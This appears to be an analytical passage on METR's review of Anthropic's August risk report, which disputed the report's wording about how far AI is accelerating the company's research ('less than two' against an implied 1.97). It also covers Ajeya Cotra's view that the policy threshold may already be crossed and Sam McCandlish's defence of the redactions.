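In its separate review of the August risk report, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's overall conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

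METR seems right about the wording. The 95% interval on the later, richer data runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Writing "not yet" because of that difference treats the estimate as far more exact than it is, and the private text shows that Anthropic knew this.

It was METR's second complaint of this kind in a year. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, staff were describing much the same situation, with AI mostly assisting research.

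Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further than the review. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she writes that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seems to have been crossed already. Her view has some support because the policy requires only a plausible cause, not a proven one, and counts expected progress. If METR's central estimate is about two and it sees no bottleneck ahead, a company could reasonably expect to pass two soon even if it hasn't yet. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained earlier pace, so if 2023 to 2025 was an unusually slow period for Anthropic, a ratio of 1.9 to that period overstates how close the company is to the threshold.

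Sam McCandlish responded for Anthropic on the day of publication and did not dispute the main finding. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He mentioned METR's view that the pace could accelerate further by default, but did not say whether he shared it.

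McCandlish defended the redactions as a trade-off. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR is worried about. This is a fair reason to keep a training method secret, but a weaker one for withholding how strong the evidence is that AI, rather than that method, caused the speed-up. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said the company was still weighing the decision. He promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy.
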